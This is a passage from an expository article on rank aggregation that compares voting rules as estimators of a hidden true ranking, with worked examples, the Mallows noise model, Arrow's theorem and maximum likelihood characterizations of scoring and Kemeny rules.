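# Voting rules as estimators of a hidden true ranking: Borda, Copeland, plurality, veto and dictatorship compared

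## The rules, the hidden order and the noise

Rank aggregation is the problem of combining several rankings of the same items into one. Committees do this when their members rank job candidates differently, and search services do it when they merge results from several engines. A voting rule is a fixed procedure for combining the rankings. Theorists often compare voting rules by whether they treat voters and candidates fairly. In some problems, though, the items have a correct order that voters cannot observe directly. Each voter reports that order with mistakes, and one can judge a rule by how often, or how nearly, it recovers the correct order.

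In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs, to order four pictures of scattered dots from fewest dots to most. The pictures held 200, 200 + x, 200 + 2x and 200 + 3x dots, too many to count comfortably, with x equal to 3, 5, 7 or 9. A smaller x made the pictures harder to tell apart. The researchers knew the correct order for every set of pictures and collected about 20 rankings of each set. The problem is how to combine those rankings into one.

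Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of what a vote is. A vote may express an idiosyncratic preference, in which case there is no point in modelling where it came from, and the purpose of voting is to find a good compromise. Or some items may be better than others in an absolute sense, and a vote is then a noisy estimate of that quality. If votes are preferences, the usual tests of a rule are axioms, such as that duplicating every vote should not change the result. If votes are estimates, one rule is better than another if it is more likely to output the true ranking, as Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) put it in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*. The second view goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, and Young (1988) revived it two centuries later in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*.

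### The rules, worked on eleven votes

Suppose eleven voters each rank three items, a, b and c, from best to worst. Four voters submit abc, two submit bac, three submit bca and two submit cab. A list of votes like this is called a profile, and a rule that turns every possible profile into one ranking of all the items is called a social welfare function. Elections often need only a winner, which is the item ranked first.

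Positional scoring rules are the simplest family. Each rule gives an item a set number of points for its place in each vote, then sorts the items by total points. A lower place never earns more than a higher one, and first place earns strictly more than last. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for the rest, so b has 5 points, a has 4 and c has 2. Veto gives one point for every place except the last, so it sorts the items by how few voters put them last. Here b has 2 last places, a has 3 and c has 6. With m items, the Borda count gives m − 1 points for first place and one fewer for each step down, ending at 0 for last. Item a gets 8 points from its four first places and 4 from its four second places, for a total of 12. Item b gets 10 + 4 = 14, and c gets 4 + 3 = 7. All three rules return bac.

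Papers scale Borda points differently. Caragiannis and colleagues give m points for first place, down to 1 for last, while *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) uses points between 1 and 0. Both scales produce the same ranking, because adding a constant to the points or rescaling them affects every item alike.

Jean-Charles de Borda justified the equal steps in *On elections by ballot* (presented in 1770 and published in 1784). A vote of abc doesn't show whether b is nearer in merit to a or to c, so he counted the two gaps as equal. He also proved that an item's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives in its head-to-head contests, because an item in position i of a vote stands above m − i others. In the eleven-vote profile, six voters rank a above b and six rank a above c, so item a again scores 12. Item b gets 5 votes against a and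 9 against c, and item c gets 5 against a and 2 against b.

A different group of rules uses the same head-to-head counts. Item x beats item y in the majority relation if more voters rank x above y than y above x. In this profile a beats b by 6 to 5, a beats c by 6 to 5, and b beats c by 9 to 2. The Copeland rule gives an item one point for each contest it wins, subtracts one for each it loses, and ranks the items by their totals. Item a scores 2, b scores 0 and c scores −2, so the Copeland ranking is abc. The size of a win has no effect, so a's one-vote margin over b counts as much as b's seven-vote margin over c. In the Borda count, b's 9 to 2 win over c puts b ahead of a. According to Barnett's *The French Connection*, this is where Borda and Condorcet disagreed. Borda added up the votes from the pairwise contests, while Condorcet used them only to decide who won each contest.

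The Kemeny rule returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to the votes. The usual measure is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order. It also equals the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items that turns one ranking into the other. The distance between abc and bca is 2, because they disagree about a and b and about a and c but agree that b is above c. For abc the total distance to the votes is 12: 0 for the four abc voters, 2 for the two bac voters, 6 for the three bca voters and 4 for the two cab voters. The total is 13 for bac and higher for every other ranking, up to 21 for cba, so the Kemeny ranking is abc. The six rankings of three items are easy to check by hand, but ten items have 3,628,800 rankings, and the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of items grows.

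A dictator rule names one voter in advance and returns that voter's ranking. On this profile, the output could be abc, bac, bca or cab, depending on who the dictator is. Ignoring the other ten votes wastes information, but the rule still satisfies the definition of a social welfare function and is a useful baseline.

| Rule | Quantity | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | first places | 4 | 5 | 2 | bac |
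| Veto | last places (fewer is better) | 3 | 2 | 6 | bac |
| Borda | points | 12 | 14 | 7 | bac |
| Copeland | wins minus losses | 2 | 0 | −2 | abc |
| Kemeny | total distance: 12 for abc, 13 for bac | | | | abc |

The disagreement is narrow, because if a single abc voter had written bac instead, b would have beaten a by 6 to 5 and every rule in the table would have returned bac. Rules can also differ much more. In Borda's own example, one of 21 voters wrote ABC, seven wrote ACB, seven BCA and six CBA. Plurality ranks them ABC, with 8, 7 and 6 first places. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third. The Borda count, with points of 3, 2 and 1, gives A 37, B 42 and C 47, which is the exact reverse of the plurality order. The Copeland ranking is also CBA, since C beats both rivals by 13 to 8 and B beats A by the same score.

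None of this can happen with only two items. Plurality, veto, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all reduce to a simple majority vote, and only the dictator rule differs. Ties are a problem with any number of items. Scoring rules in particular can give two items equal points, so the output is a weak ranking (one that allows ties) until a further procedure separates them.

Nothing in the eleven votes settles whether abc or bac is the better answer. That depends on how voters go wrong.

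### Condorcet's account of error

Condorcet came to elections from the broader question of how sure people can be that a group has decided correctly. A jury's verdict is correct if it matches whether the accused committed the crime. Condorcet extended this idea to elections and legislatures, where the correct choice was the one that would best serve the common good. If voters choose between two options and each is independently right with probability p above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. At p = 2/3, a single voter is right 67% of the time, and the majority in a group of eleven is right about 88% of the time.

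Condorcet had more trouble with three or more options. Elkind and Slinko (2016), in *Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, set out the assumptions. Every voter judges every pair of items correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half. Judgments are independent across pairs and across voters. Each voter's judgments together form a ranking. This last assumption contradicts independence across pairs, because a voter who judges three pairs independently may decide that a is better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, which is a cycle rather than a ranking.

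There are two ways to handle cyclic votes, and scholars disagree about which Condorcet intended. One is to accept them, because they still carry information about the truth. The other is to have the voter discard a cyclic set of judgments and start again until a ranking comes out. Statisticians call the second approach the Mallows model, after a 1957 paper by Colin Mallows. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, call it the noisy orders model.

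Its formula follows in a few steps. With m items there are M = m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Take a ranking at Kendall tau distance d from the true order. To produce it in a single pass, the voter must get M − d pairs right and d pairs wrong, which has probability p^(M−d) × (1 − p)^d. Write φ for (1 − p)/p, the odds of a wrong judgment. The probability is then p^M × φ^d, and the factor p^M is the same for every ranking. Redrawing the cyclic passes scales all the rankings up by a common factor, so what remains is

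Pr[vote | true order] = φ^d / Z,

where Z is the sum of φ^d over all possible rankings. Each additional pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability of a vote by φ.

Suppose the true order is abc and φ = 0.5, so p = 2/3. The table gives the chance of each outcome in one pass and of each final vote.

| Vote | Pairs in the wrong order | One pass | After redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 8/27 | 8/21 |
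| acb | 1 | 4/27 | 4/21 |
| bac | 1 | 4/27 | 4/21 |
| bca | 2 | 2/27 | 2/21 |
| cab | 2 | 2/27 | 2/21 |
| cba | 3 | 1/27 | 1/21 |
| either cycle | | 6/27 | redrawn |

Redrawing makes items far apart in the true order easier to rank correctly than neighbours, although the voter starts with the same p for every pair. In the final votes, a stands above b with probability 14/21, which is still 2/3, and the same holds for b and c. But a stands above c with probability 16/21, or about 76%. This is more believable than an equal probability for every pair, because 200 dots and 215 should be easier to tell apart than 200 and 205.

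A φ near 0 means that nearly every vote matches the true order, and a φ near 1 means that all rankings are almost equally likely. Between these extremes, the share of pairs that voters misorder at a given φ depends on the number of items. At φ = 0.5, a voter misorders on average about 30% of the pairs when there are three items, 16% when there are ten, and 4% when there are fifty. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) warns experimenters about this dependence. In its calculations, the chance that the truly best item wins under plurality or Borda stays roughly constant as items are added at a fixed φ, but falls in a rescaled version of the model that fixes the expected share of misordered pairs instead. Comparisons of rules across different numbers of items can therefore depend on which of these two quantities the experimenter fixes.

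Condorcet proposed a method for turning votes into an answer. Each voter ranks the alternatives by merit, and the majority decides each pairwise proposition ("a is better than b"). If the majority verdicts contradict each other, one deletes those with the least support until they no longer do. Condorcet gave no worked example of the deletion step, and readers have struggled with it. The nineteenth-century mathematician Isaac Todhunter, whom Barnett quotes, found its "obscurity and self-contradiction" to be "without any parallel". Young's reading turned it into a precise statistical method, which picks the order that makes the observed votes most probable. Under the Mallows model, that order is the Kemeny ranking.

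Few people defend the model as a literal description of voters. It assumes that all voters are equally reliable and uses a single number to represent all the difficulty in the task. Young, who did more than anyone to rehabilitate the model, wrote that it was "almost certainly not correct in its details". Elkind and Shah (2014), in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, call it somewhat unrealistic and attribute its popularity partly to its single adjustable number. The model is best treated as a controlled setting for working out exactly what each rule does.

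### What counts as success

Even with the noise fully specified, "recovers the true order" can mean several things. The strictest is exact recovery, where the output must match the whole true order. Caragiannis and colleagues use this standard and define a rule's accuracy for a given number of votes as its chance of exact recovery under the true order least favourable to it. This definition gives zero accuracy to a rule that ignores the votes and always outputs abc, even though that rule is always right when the true order is abc.

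Under exact recovery, a ranking of ten items that swaps only the last two fails just as much as one that is completely reversed. A less strict measure is the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs, which is the average Kendall tau distance between the output and the true ranking. If the purpose is to pick one item, such as the best of several designs, all that matters is whether the top item is right.

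The dictator rule shows how different these numbers can be. With three items and φ = 0.5, the dictator's vote is a single draw from the table above. It matches the whole true order with probability 8/21, or 38%, and puts the right item on top with probability 12/21, or 57%. The average number of pairs it misorders is 19/21, or about 0.9 out of 3. Adding voters does not improve any of these figures.

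The measures can also lead to different conclusions from the same votes. If all six orders were equally likely to be the true one before the vote in the eleven-vote profile, then by Bayes' rule the probability of each order given the votes is proportional to φ raised to that order's total distance from the profile. This gives φ^12 for abc, φ^13 for bac, φ^14 for bca, and φ^19, φ^20 and φ^21 for acb, cab and cba. The results for moderate and heavy noise are as follows.

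| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the true order is abc | 57% | 25% |
| Chance that the true order is bac | 28% | 22% |
| Expected wrong pairs if one answers abc | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| Expected wrong pairs if one answers bac | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| Chance that a is the best item | 57% | 37% |
| Chance that b is the best item | 43% | 43% |

At φ = 0.5, abc is the best answer by every measure, and the Copeland and Kemeny rules return it. At φ = 0.9, the measures give different answers. The most likely order is still abc, as it is at every φ below 1. But b is now more likely than a to be the best item, because bac and bca, which both put b first, are nearly as probable as abc, while acb, the only other order that puts a first, is much less likely. The answer with the fewest expected mistakes is bac, which Borda, plurality and veto return. The switch comes at a φ of about 0.64, where a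 voter judges a pair correctly about 61% of the time.

Condorcet already understood that the top of the most likely ranking need not be the item most likely to be best, according to Elkind and Slinko. Procaccia and colleagues later proved a general version for the Mallows model, which Elkind and Shah restate: as the noise becomes very heavy, the item most likely to be best is always a Borda winner, and as it becomes very light, that item is always on top of some Kemeny ranking. (Young had reached a similar conclusion about heavy noise. Elkind and Shah point out that the calculation seems to use the version of the model without redrawing, although Young meant to study rankings.)

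The split also appears in averages over many profiles. Mao and colleagues simulated ten voters ranking four items with Condorcet's noise. Kemeny misordered slightly fewer pairs than Borda when p was above 0.6, but Borda misordered fewer under heavier noise, even though Kemeny returns the most likely whole order at every p.

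## Why some rules always return a ranking

Every rule returned a ranking on the eleven votes above, but on some other sets of votes, the results of pairwise majority voting don't fit any ranking. Whether a rule can fail in this way is a matter of logic, independent of noise. A ranking that allows ties must be complete, meaning that for any two items, it puts one above the other or ties them. It must also be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as high as y, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z.

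### Sorting by a number

Some rules compute a number for each item from the votes and rank x above y exactly when x's number is larger. Such a rule always returns a ranking, possibly with ties, however it computes the numbers. The result is complete because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive because "at least as large as" is a transitive relation between numbers. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) uses this method as a general way to build social welfare functions.

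Borda, plurality and veto plainly give each item a score and sort the items by score. Copeland does too, though less obviously, because it starts from head-to-head contests whose results can contradict one another. It uses those results only to count each item's wins and losses, then sorts the items by those counts.

A dictatorship always returns a ranking because it copies one vote, and every vote is a ranking. The Kemeny rule does too, because it chooses from all possible rankings, although several may tie for the smallest total distance from the votes.

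### Majorities that form a cycle

Pairwise majority voting returns the majority relation itself, without computing scores. If three voters submit the rankings abc, bca and cab, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1. Every ranking of the three items therefore contradicts at least one of these majorities. For this reason, Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, does not count majority rule as a social welfare function.

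Each item in this profile has one win and one loss, so Copeland scores every item 0 and returns a three-way tie. Borda also ties all three, with 3 points each, as do plurality and veto. Kemeny rules out three of the six possible orders, because abc, bca and cab each have a total distance of 4 from the votes and the others have 5.

That small difference matters for estimation. Suppose all six orders were equally likely beforehand and the voters follow the Mallows model with φ = 0.5. Each of the three submitted orders then has a 22% chance of being the true one, and each of the others has an 11% chance. Breaking the Borda count's three-way tie at random gives the true order 17% of the time, while copying any one voter gives it 22% of the time, so a dictator does better than the Borda count on this unusual profile.

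With an odd number of voters, Copeland returns a ranking without ties only when the majority relation has no cycle. If all m items have different scores, their numbers of wins must be m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 0. The item with m − 1 wins beats every other item, the item with m − 2 wins beats all the rest, and so on down the list. The majority relation is therefore already a ranking.

Cycles do happen in real elections. In November 2022, voters in one district of Oakland, California, chose among three candidates for the school board. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, report that Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes head to head, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Copeland ties all three. Adding up each candidate's margins, which gives the Borda order when ballots are complete, puts Resnick first with +258, just ahead of Hutchinson with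 +253. Overriding the smallest of the three majorities, which is what Kemeny does with three items, puts Hutchinson first. (Hutchinson won the seat, under a different rule that eliminates candidates in rounds.)

### Ties

Sorting items by score always gives a ranking only because ties are allowed, and some rules produce many ties. Three voters can put at most three of ten items first, so plurality leaves at least seven items tied at zero. To rank m items without ties, plurality needs m different totals, which add up to at least 0 + 1 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2. Each voter adds one point, so ranking four items without ties takes at least 6 voters, and ranking ten takes at least 45. The same bound applies to veto, which counts last places instead of first places. Borda can rank any number of items without ties from a single vote.

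No choice of scores can remove all ties if the rule treats all voters alike (anonymity) and all items alike (neutrality). Maskin's paper gives a short proof, using the three cyclic votes again. Suppose a rule puts a above b on the votes abc, bca and cab. If we rename a to b, b to c and c to a, then by neutrality the rule must put b above c on the renamed votes. These are bca, cab and abc, the same three ballots cast by different voters, so by anonymity the output is the same as before. The rule therefore also puts b above c on the original votes. Renaming once more shows that it puts c above a, so the output is a cycle, which is a contradiction. Starting from b above a gives the reverse cycle, so the rule must tie all three items.

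The dictator rule avoids ties by treating voters differently. Breaking ties alphabetically treats items differently, and breaking them at random means that the same votes can give different outputs. A rule could also return several strict rankings, but *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* prefers one weak ranking because it treats all voters alike and all items alike while still giving a single answer.

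### How often cycles occur

With three voters and three items, the chance of a cycle under the Mallows model has a simple formula. In the cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each majority needs at least two supporters, so the three majorities need at least six supporting judgments in all. Each voter can supply at most two, because a ballot with all three would itself be a cycle. So every voter supplies exactly two and every majority has exactly two supporters, which happens only when the three ballots are abc, bca and cab.

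Three voters can hold those ballots in 6 ways. If the true order is abc, the ballots lie at distances 0, 2 and 2 from it, so each way has probability φ^4/Z^3. The opposite cycle requires the ballots acb, bac and cba, at distances 1, 1 and 3, so each way has probability φ^5/Z^3. Adding the two cases gives

Pr[cycle] = 6(φ^4 + φ^5) / Z^3, where Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ^2).

At φ = 1, where every ranking is equally likely on each ballot, this probability is 12/216, or 5.6%. It is 5.5% at φ = 0.9, 3.1% at φ = 0.5 and 0.35% at φ = 0.2.

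When ballots are purely random, cycles become more common as the electorate grows. For three items, the probability of a cycle approaches about 8.8%, a result that Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, traces to Guilbaud in 1952. Each voter's ranking can be coded as three signs, with +1 if a is above b and −1 otherwise, and likewise for b above c and c above a. The three signs are never all equal in a single ranking. The signs for a–b and b–c agree in two of the six rankings and differ in four, so their correlation is −1/3, as it is for the other pairs of signs. With many voters, the margins in the three contests behave like normal variables with these correlations. A cycle occurs when all three margins have the same sign, which has probability 1 − 3 arccos(−1/3)/(2π). Under the Mallows model with φ below 1, the probability of a cycle instead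 tends to 0 as votes accumulate, because the truly best item beats every rival with a probability that tends to 1, as Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) note in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*.

The figure of 8.8% assumes that every ballot is equally likely. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) instead treats every possible tally of the six rankings as equally likely, and the limit falls to 1/16. More items make a paradox more likely. According to *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022), if three voters submit random ballots on a long list of items, the chance that some item beats all the others is proportional to one over the square root of the number of items, so four times as many items halve it. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that the chance of a paradox reaches its highest possible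 level when random voters come close to a tie on every pair.

Votes in public elections are far from random, and they usually produce a Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate who beats every other one head to head. Todd and Volić found that such a winner was missing in 2 of 538 ranked-ballot elections in the United States, 14 of 1,070 in Scotland and none of 328 in Australia. It was missing in about 26% of 22,309 polls on a free internet voting service. These polls tend to be small, and those with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. An exact tie between two options can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, so 26% overstates the share with cycles at the top. The figure still suggests that cycles can be a problem when combining a few dozen rankings of many items, which is closer to the usual estimation problem than a parliamentary election is.

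### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1950 whether some other way of settling each pair might avoid cycles. His theorem concerns rules that return a weak ranking for every possible profile of at least three items and at least two voters, and it adds two conditions. Unanimity (the Pareto principle) requires the output to put x above y if every voter does. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the output's order of x and y to depend only on how each voter orders those two, and not on where anyone places a third item. Arrow proved that only dictator rules satisfy both conditions.

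A standard proof uses decisive groups. A group of voters is decisive if, for every pair of items x and y, the output ranks x above y whenever every member of the group does, however the others vote. Unanimity makes the whole electorate decisive. The proof then shrinks this group to one voter in two steps, which *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls field expansion and group contraction.

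Field expansion starts from a group G that gets its way on one pair, x over y, when everyone outside G prefers y to x. Suppose z is any third item, the members of G vote xyz, and everyone else puts y on top, with x and z below it in any order. The output has x above y because G gets its way, and y above z because all voters agree, so by transitivity it has x above z. By independence, the output's order of x and z depends only on how the voters order those two items. The outsiders could order them either way, so G always gets its way on x over z. A similar profile, in which the members of G vote zxy and everyone else puts x last, shows that G always gets its way on z over y. Repeating these two steps from the new pairs reaches every pair of items, so G is decisive.

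For group contraction, take a decisive group with at least two members and split it into two smaller groups, G1 and G2. Let G1 vote abc, let G2 vote bca, and let everyone else vote cab. All of G1 and G2 put b above c, so the output does too. There are now two possibilities:

- The output puts a above c. Only G1 voted that way, so G1 has prevailed against everyone else, and by field expansion it is decisive.
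- The output does not put a above c. Then b is above c, and c is at least level with a, so b is above a. Only G2 voted that way, so G2 is decisive.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Repeated splitting leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator. The argument uses the profile from Condorcet's cycle, with groups in place of individual voters.

Mossel gives a shorter proof for the case where the same yes-or-no function decides every pair. It shows that a cycle is possible whenever the function depends on more than one voter, say voters 1 and 2. Some set of votes by the others lets voter 1 decide between a and b, and another lets voter 2 decide between b and c. The votes on c and a can then be chosen so that every ballot remains a valid ranking whichever way those two voters decide. This fixes the result for c and a. If c beats a, for example, the two voters can complete a cycle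 by making a beat b and b beat c.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, drop transitivity but keep Arrow's other conditions. They prove that some profile must then give a cycle through all the items, however many there are. Such a cycle leaves no item in first, second or last place, whereas a cycle among only three items can still leave a fourth that beats everything.

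### What sorting by a number gives up

Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all return rankings, satisfy unanimity and have no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem they must violate independence. (Plurality and veto violate it as well, and they also miss unanimity by a technicality. If nobody puts x or y first, plurality ties them at zero even when every voter prefers x.)

The eleven-vote profile shows the violation. Borda ranked b above a there, by 14 points to 12. If we delete c from every ballot, a beats b by 6 votes to 5, although no voter has changed their mind about a and b. Strictly, Arrow's condition concerns a fixed list of items, not deletion, and *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) notes that people sometimes confuse the two, allegedly including Arrow. Borda also violates the strict condition. If c stays on the list but moves to the bottom of every ballot, the Borda scores are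 17 for a, 16 for b and 0 for c.

Copeland passes this test, ranking a above b both before and after c moves to the bottom, but it violates independence on other votes. It ties a and b on the cyclic votes abc, bca and cab. If c moves to the bottom of every ballot, Copeland ranks a above b, even though no voter has changed their ranking of those two.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the votes represent. Arrow's condition protects an election from spoilers. In Maskin's example, 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump, because the 25% who rank Rubio first would otherwise rank Kasich first.

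If votes are estimates, however, the position of a third item is evidence about the order of the other two. Under the Mallows model with φ = 0.5, if all six orders are equally likely at the start, a single ballot abc makes it 67% likely that a is truly above b. A ballot acb makes it 76% likely, because a voter is less likely to put two items in the wrong order with a third between them than side by side. A rule that satisfies Arrow's condition has to treat the two ballots as equal evidence about a and b.

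### A weaker condition that leads to Borda

Maskin makes a parallel argument about preferences. Suppose an observer knows how a voter orders three items but not how strongly the voter feels, and has no prior reason to treat any item differently from the others. The observer should expect a stronger preference between x and y when z is ranked between them. Arrow's condition forbids a rule from using this information. Maskin's modified condition requires a rule to rank x and y the same way in two profiles only if each voter orders x and y the same way in both, with the same number of items between them.

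Borda satisfies the modified condition, because the difference in points a ballot gives x and y depends only on how many places apart they are. In the eleven-vote profile, c stood between b and a on the three bca ballots. Moving c to the bottom put b and a next to each other, so b lost 3 points relative to a, going from 2 points ahead to 1 point behind. Plurality violates the condition. If the 25% who rank Rubio first move him to last place, Kasich and Trump stay next to each other on those ballots, but the plurality winner changes from Trump to Kasich.

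Copeland violates it too. Suppose the ballots are abc, bca and cab, so all three items are tied, and the first ballot then changes to cab. Items a and b are still next to each other in the same order on that ballot, but c now beats both of them and a beats b, so Copeland ranks a above b. Borda still ties a and b, with 2 points each.

Maskin then proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition together with anonymity, neutrality and some mild requirements. One of these is that an item never falls in the resulting ranking because voters move it up. Another, ranking consistency, requires that if separate groups of voters produce the same strict ranking, its top item also comes top when the groups merge.

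With three candidates, ranking consistency is needed. Gendler constructed rules for this case that satisfy the modified condition and the usual symmetry and monotonicity requirements but are not Borda. One of them, which Maskin reproduces, splits the Borda difference between two candidates into two parts and multiplies each by a factor between 6 and 7 that depends on the votes. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2025) proves that with four or more candidates and a finite electorate, only three rules satisfy the modified condition, anonymity and neutrality: Borda, reversed Borda, and the rule that ties everything. Of these, only Borda satisfies unanimity.

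This is a strong result for anyone who accepts the modified condition, but some may reject it because, under Borda, an item with no chance of winning can still decide the order of two others by being ranked between them on some ballots, as c did above. The Split Cycle method in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* relaxes independence differently. It also drops the requirement of a full ranking and requires only that the defeats between candidates contain no cycle.

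### When the truth may be a cycle

So far a cycle has counted as a failure because the hidden truth was assumed to be a ranking. Elkind and Shah drop that assumption. Suppose that speed, cost and safety rank three designs abc, bca and cab, and that one design is better than another if it is better on most criteria. The correct comparisons then form a cycle. Votes can also be cyclic when voters answer one pair at a time from a long list, or when each "voter" is a country or another group whose members disagree.

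In this model, the truth can be any set of pairwise verdicts, and each voter copies each verdict correctly with probability p, independently of the rest. Voters do not redraw verdicts that form a cycle. Because the pairs are independent, the most probable truth is the set of majority verdicts, even if cyclic. Pairwise majority voting is therefore the correct estimator, and its failure to guarantee a ranking is not a defect.

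Under the model, the truth behind the eleven votes can be any of the six rankings or either of two cycles. The cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a disagrees with the voters' judgments 13 times, as often as the ranking bac does. If all eight possible truths were equally likely at first and φ = 0.5, abc has a probability of 44%, compared with 57% when only rankings were possible. There is a 22% chance that the truth is a cycle, in which case no item is best.

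Elkind and Shah focus on picking the item most likely to beat all the others. This problem is NP-hard in the ranking model, but their model needs only one short calculation per item. Item a's score is the product, over all rivals x, of 1 + φ^(votes for a over x minus votes for x over a), and the item with the lowest score is the most probable winner. When the noise is very heavy, both models always pick a Borda winner. When it is very light, their model follows a rule due to Nicolaus Tideman and picks an item whose defeats have the smallest total margin, whereas the ranking model picks a Kemeny winner. In their simulations, their model approximated the ranking model well, so it can be useful even to someone who believes the truth is a ranking.

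### Valid and wrong

Sorting the items from the lowest Borda score to the highest also gives a complete and transitive ranking for every profile. This rule treats all voters alike and all items alike, and it satisfies Maskin's modified condition. With many reasonably accurate votes, it will almost always return the true order backwards. A rule that always returns abc also gives a complete and transitive ranking, and it even satisfies Arrow's independence condition.

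Sensible rules, too, produce cycles less often than they produce wrong rankings. With three voters and three items again, and φ = 0.5, the majority relation is a cycle 3.1% of the time. It equals the true order 49.1% of the time, compared with 38% for a dictator. In the remaining 47.8% of cases, pairwise majority voting returns a valid ranking that is wrong.

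## Which rules are the most likely answer under some noise

A voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator if it returns the ranking that, if true, would make the observed votes most probable. If all rankings were equally likely to be true before the vote, this is also the ranking most likely to be true afterwards, so no other rule has a better chance of recovering the true ranking exactly. Which rule does this depends on the noise in the votes. One can derive the rule from a noise model, or start with a familiar rule and look for a noise model under which it is the maximum likelihood estimator.

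### Kemeny under the Mallows model

Under the Mallows model, a vote at distance d from the true order has probability φ^d / Z. Voters err independently, so the probability of a whole profile is the product of these terms, and the exponents add up:

Pr[profile | true order r] = φ^D(r) / Z^n,

where D(r) is the total Kendall tau distance from r to the n votes. Z is the same for every true order, because renaming the items turns one true order into another without changing any distances. Since φ is below 1, the probability is highest where D(r) is lowest, which is at the Kemeny ranking. The answer is the same for every φ, so nobody needs to know how noisy the voters are. Caragiannis and colleagues add that no rule reaches a given accuracy with fewer votes under this model.

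Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, works through an example from Condorcet in which 60 voters produce a cycle: 33 rank a above b, 42 rank b above c, and 35 rank c above a. The order bca agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 of the voters' 180 pairwise judgments, abc agrees with 100, bac with 94, and the other three orders with 86 or fewer. Each extra agreement multiplies the probability by 1/φ, so bca is 16 times as probable as abc if φ = 0.5, but only 1.5 times if φ = 0.9. As in the Oakland election, Kemeny overturns the smallest majority, here a's win over b. Borda gives the order bac for the same votes.

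John Kemeny proposed his voting rule in 1959 without a noise model, as the compromise closest to the voters' rankings. *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules* gives conditions under which choosing the nearest consensus and choosing the most likely truth lead to the same rule.

### Noise that fits a scoring rule

Conitzer and Sandholm asked which common voting rules are maximum likelihood estimators for some noise model in which votes are independent and identically distributed given the true order. Every positional scoring rule is an estimator of this kind.

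Their proof constructs the noise. It assigns the number m to the top item of the true order, m − 1 to the next, and so on down to 1. To find the weight of a vote, raise each item's number to the power of the points that the vote gives the item, and multiply the results. With three items and the true order abc,

weight of a vote = 3^(points for a) × 2^(points for b) × 1^(points for c).

Under Borda, for example, a vote of bac gives 1 point to a and 2 points to b, so its weight is 3 × 4 = 12. Dividing each weight by the sum of all six weights gives the probabilities.

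| Vote | Borda's noise (of 48) | Plurality's noise (of 12) | Veto's noise (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| bac | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| acb | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| bca | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| cab | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| cba | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying the weights of several votes adds their exponents, and these sums are the items' total scores. In the eleven-vote profile, the Borda scores were 12 for a, 14 for b and 7 for c. The weight of the profile is therefore 3^12 × 2^14 if the truth is abc and 3^14 × 2^12 if it is bac, and the second weight is 2.25 times the first. The product is largest when the largest number goes with the highest score, the next largest with the next highest, and so on, which is the order the scoring rule returns. Any decreasing positive numbers would work in place of 3, 2 and 1, and numbers closer together describe noisier voters.

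Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, prove that a rule that treats all items alike is a maximum likelihood estimator under some noise model if and only if it scores whole rankings. Each vote gives every possible ranking some number of points, and the ranking with the most points wins. The proof uses logarithms to turn a product of probabilities into a sum of points, and exponentials to turn points back into probabilities. Under the Kemeny rule, for example, a vote gives a ranking one point for each pair of items that both put in the same order.

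Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, extends this to group decisions of any kind and shows that a rule that works by points may not be a maximum likelihood estimator if it doesn't treat all answers alike. For example, the rule that always returns abc works by points, because every vote can give abc one point and every other ranking none, but it is not a maximum likelihood estimator. The probabilities of the six possible votes add up to 1 whichever order is true, so they can't all be higher under abc than under bac. Some vote is therefore at least as probable under bac, and if that is the only vote cast, abc is not the single most likely order. The rule makes sense only for someone who strongly believed in abc beforehand.

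### How believable the noise is

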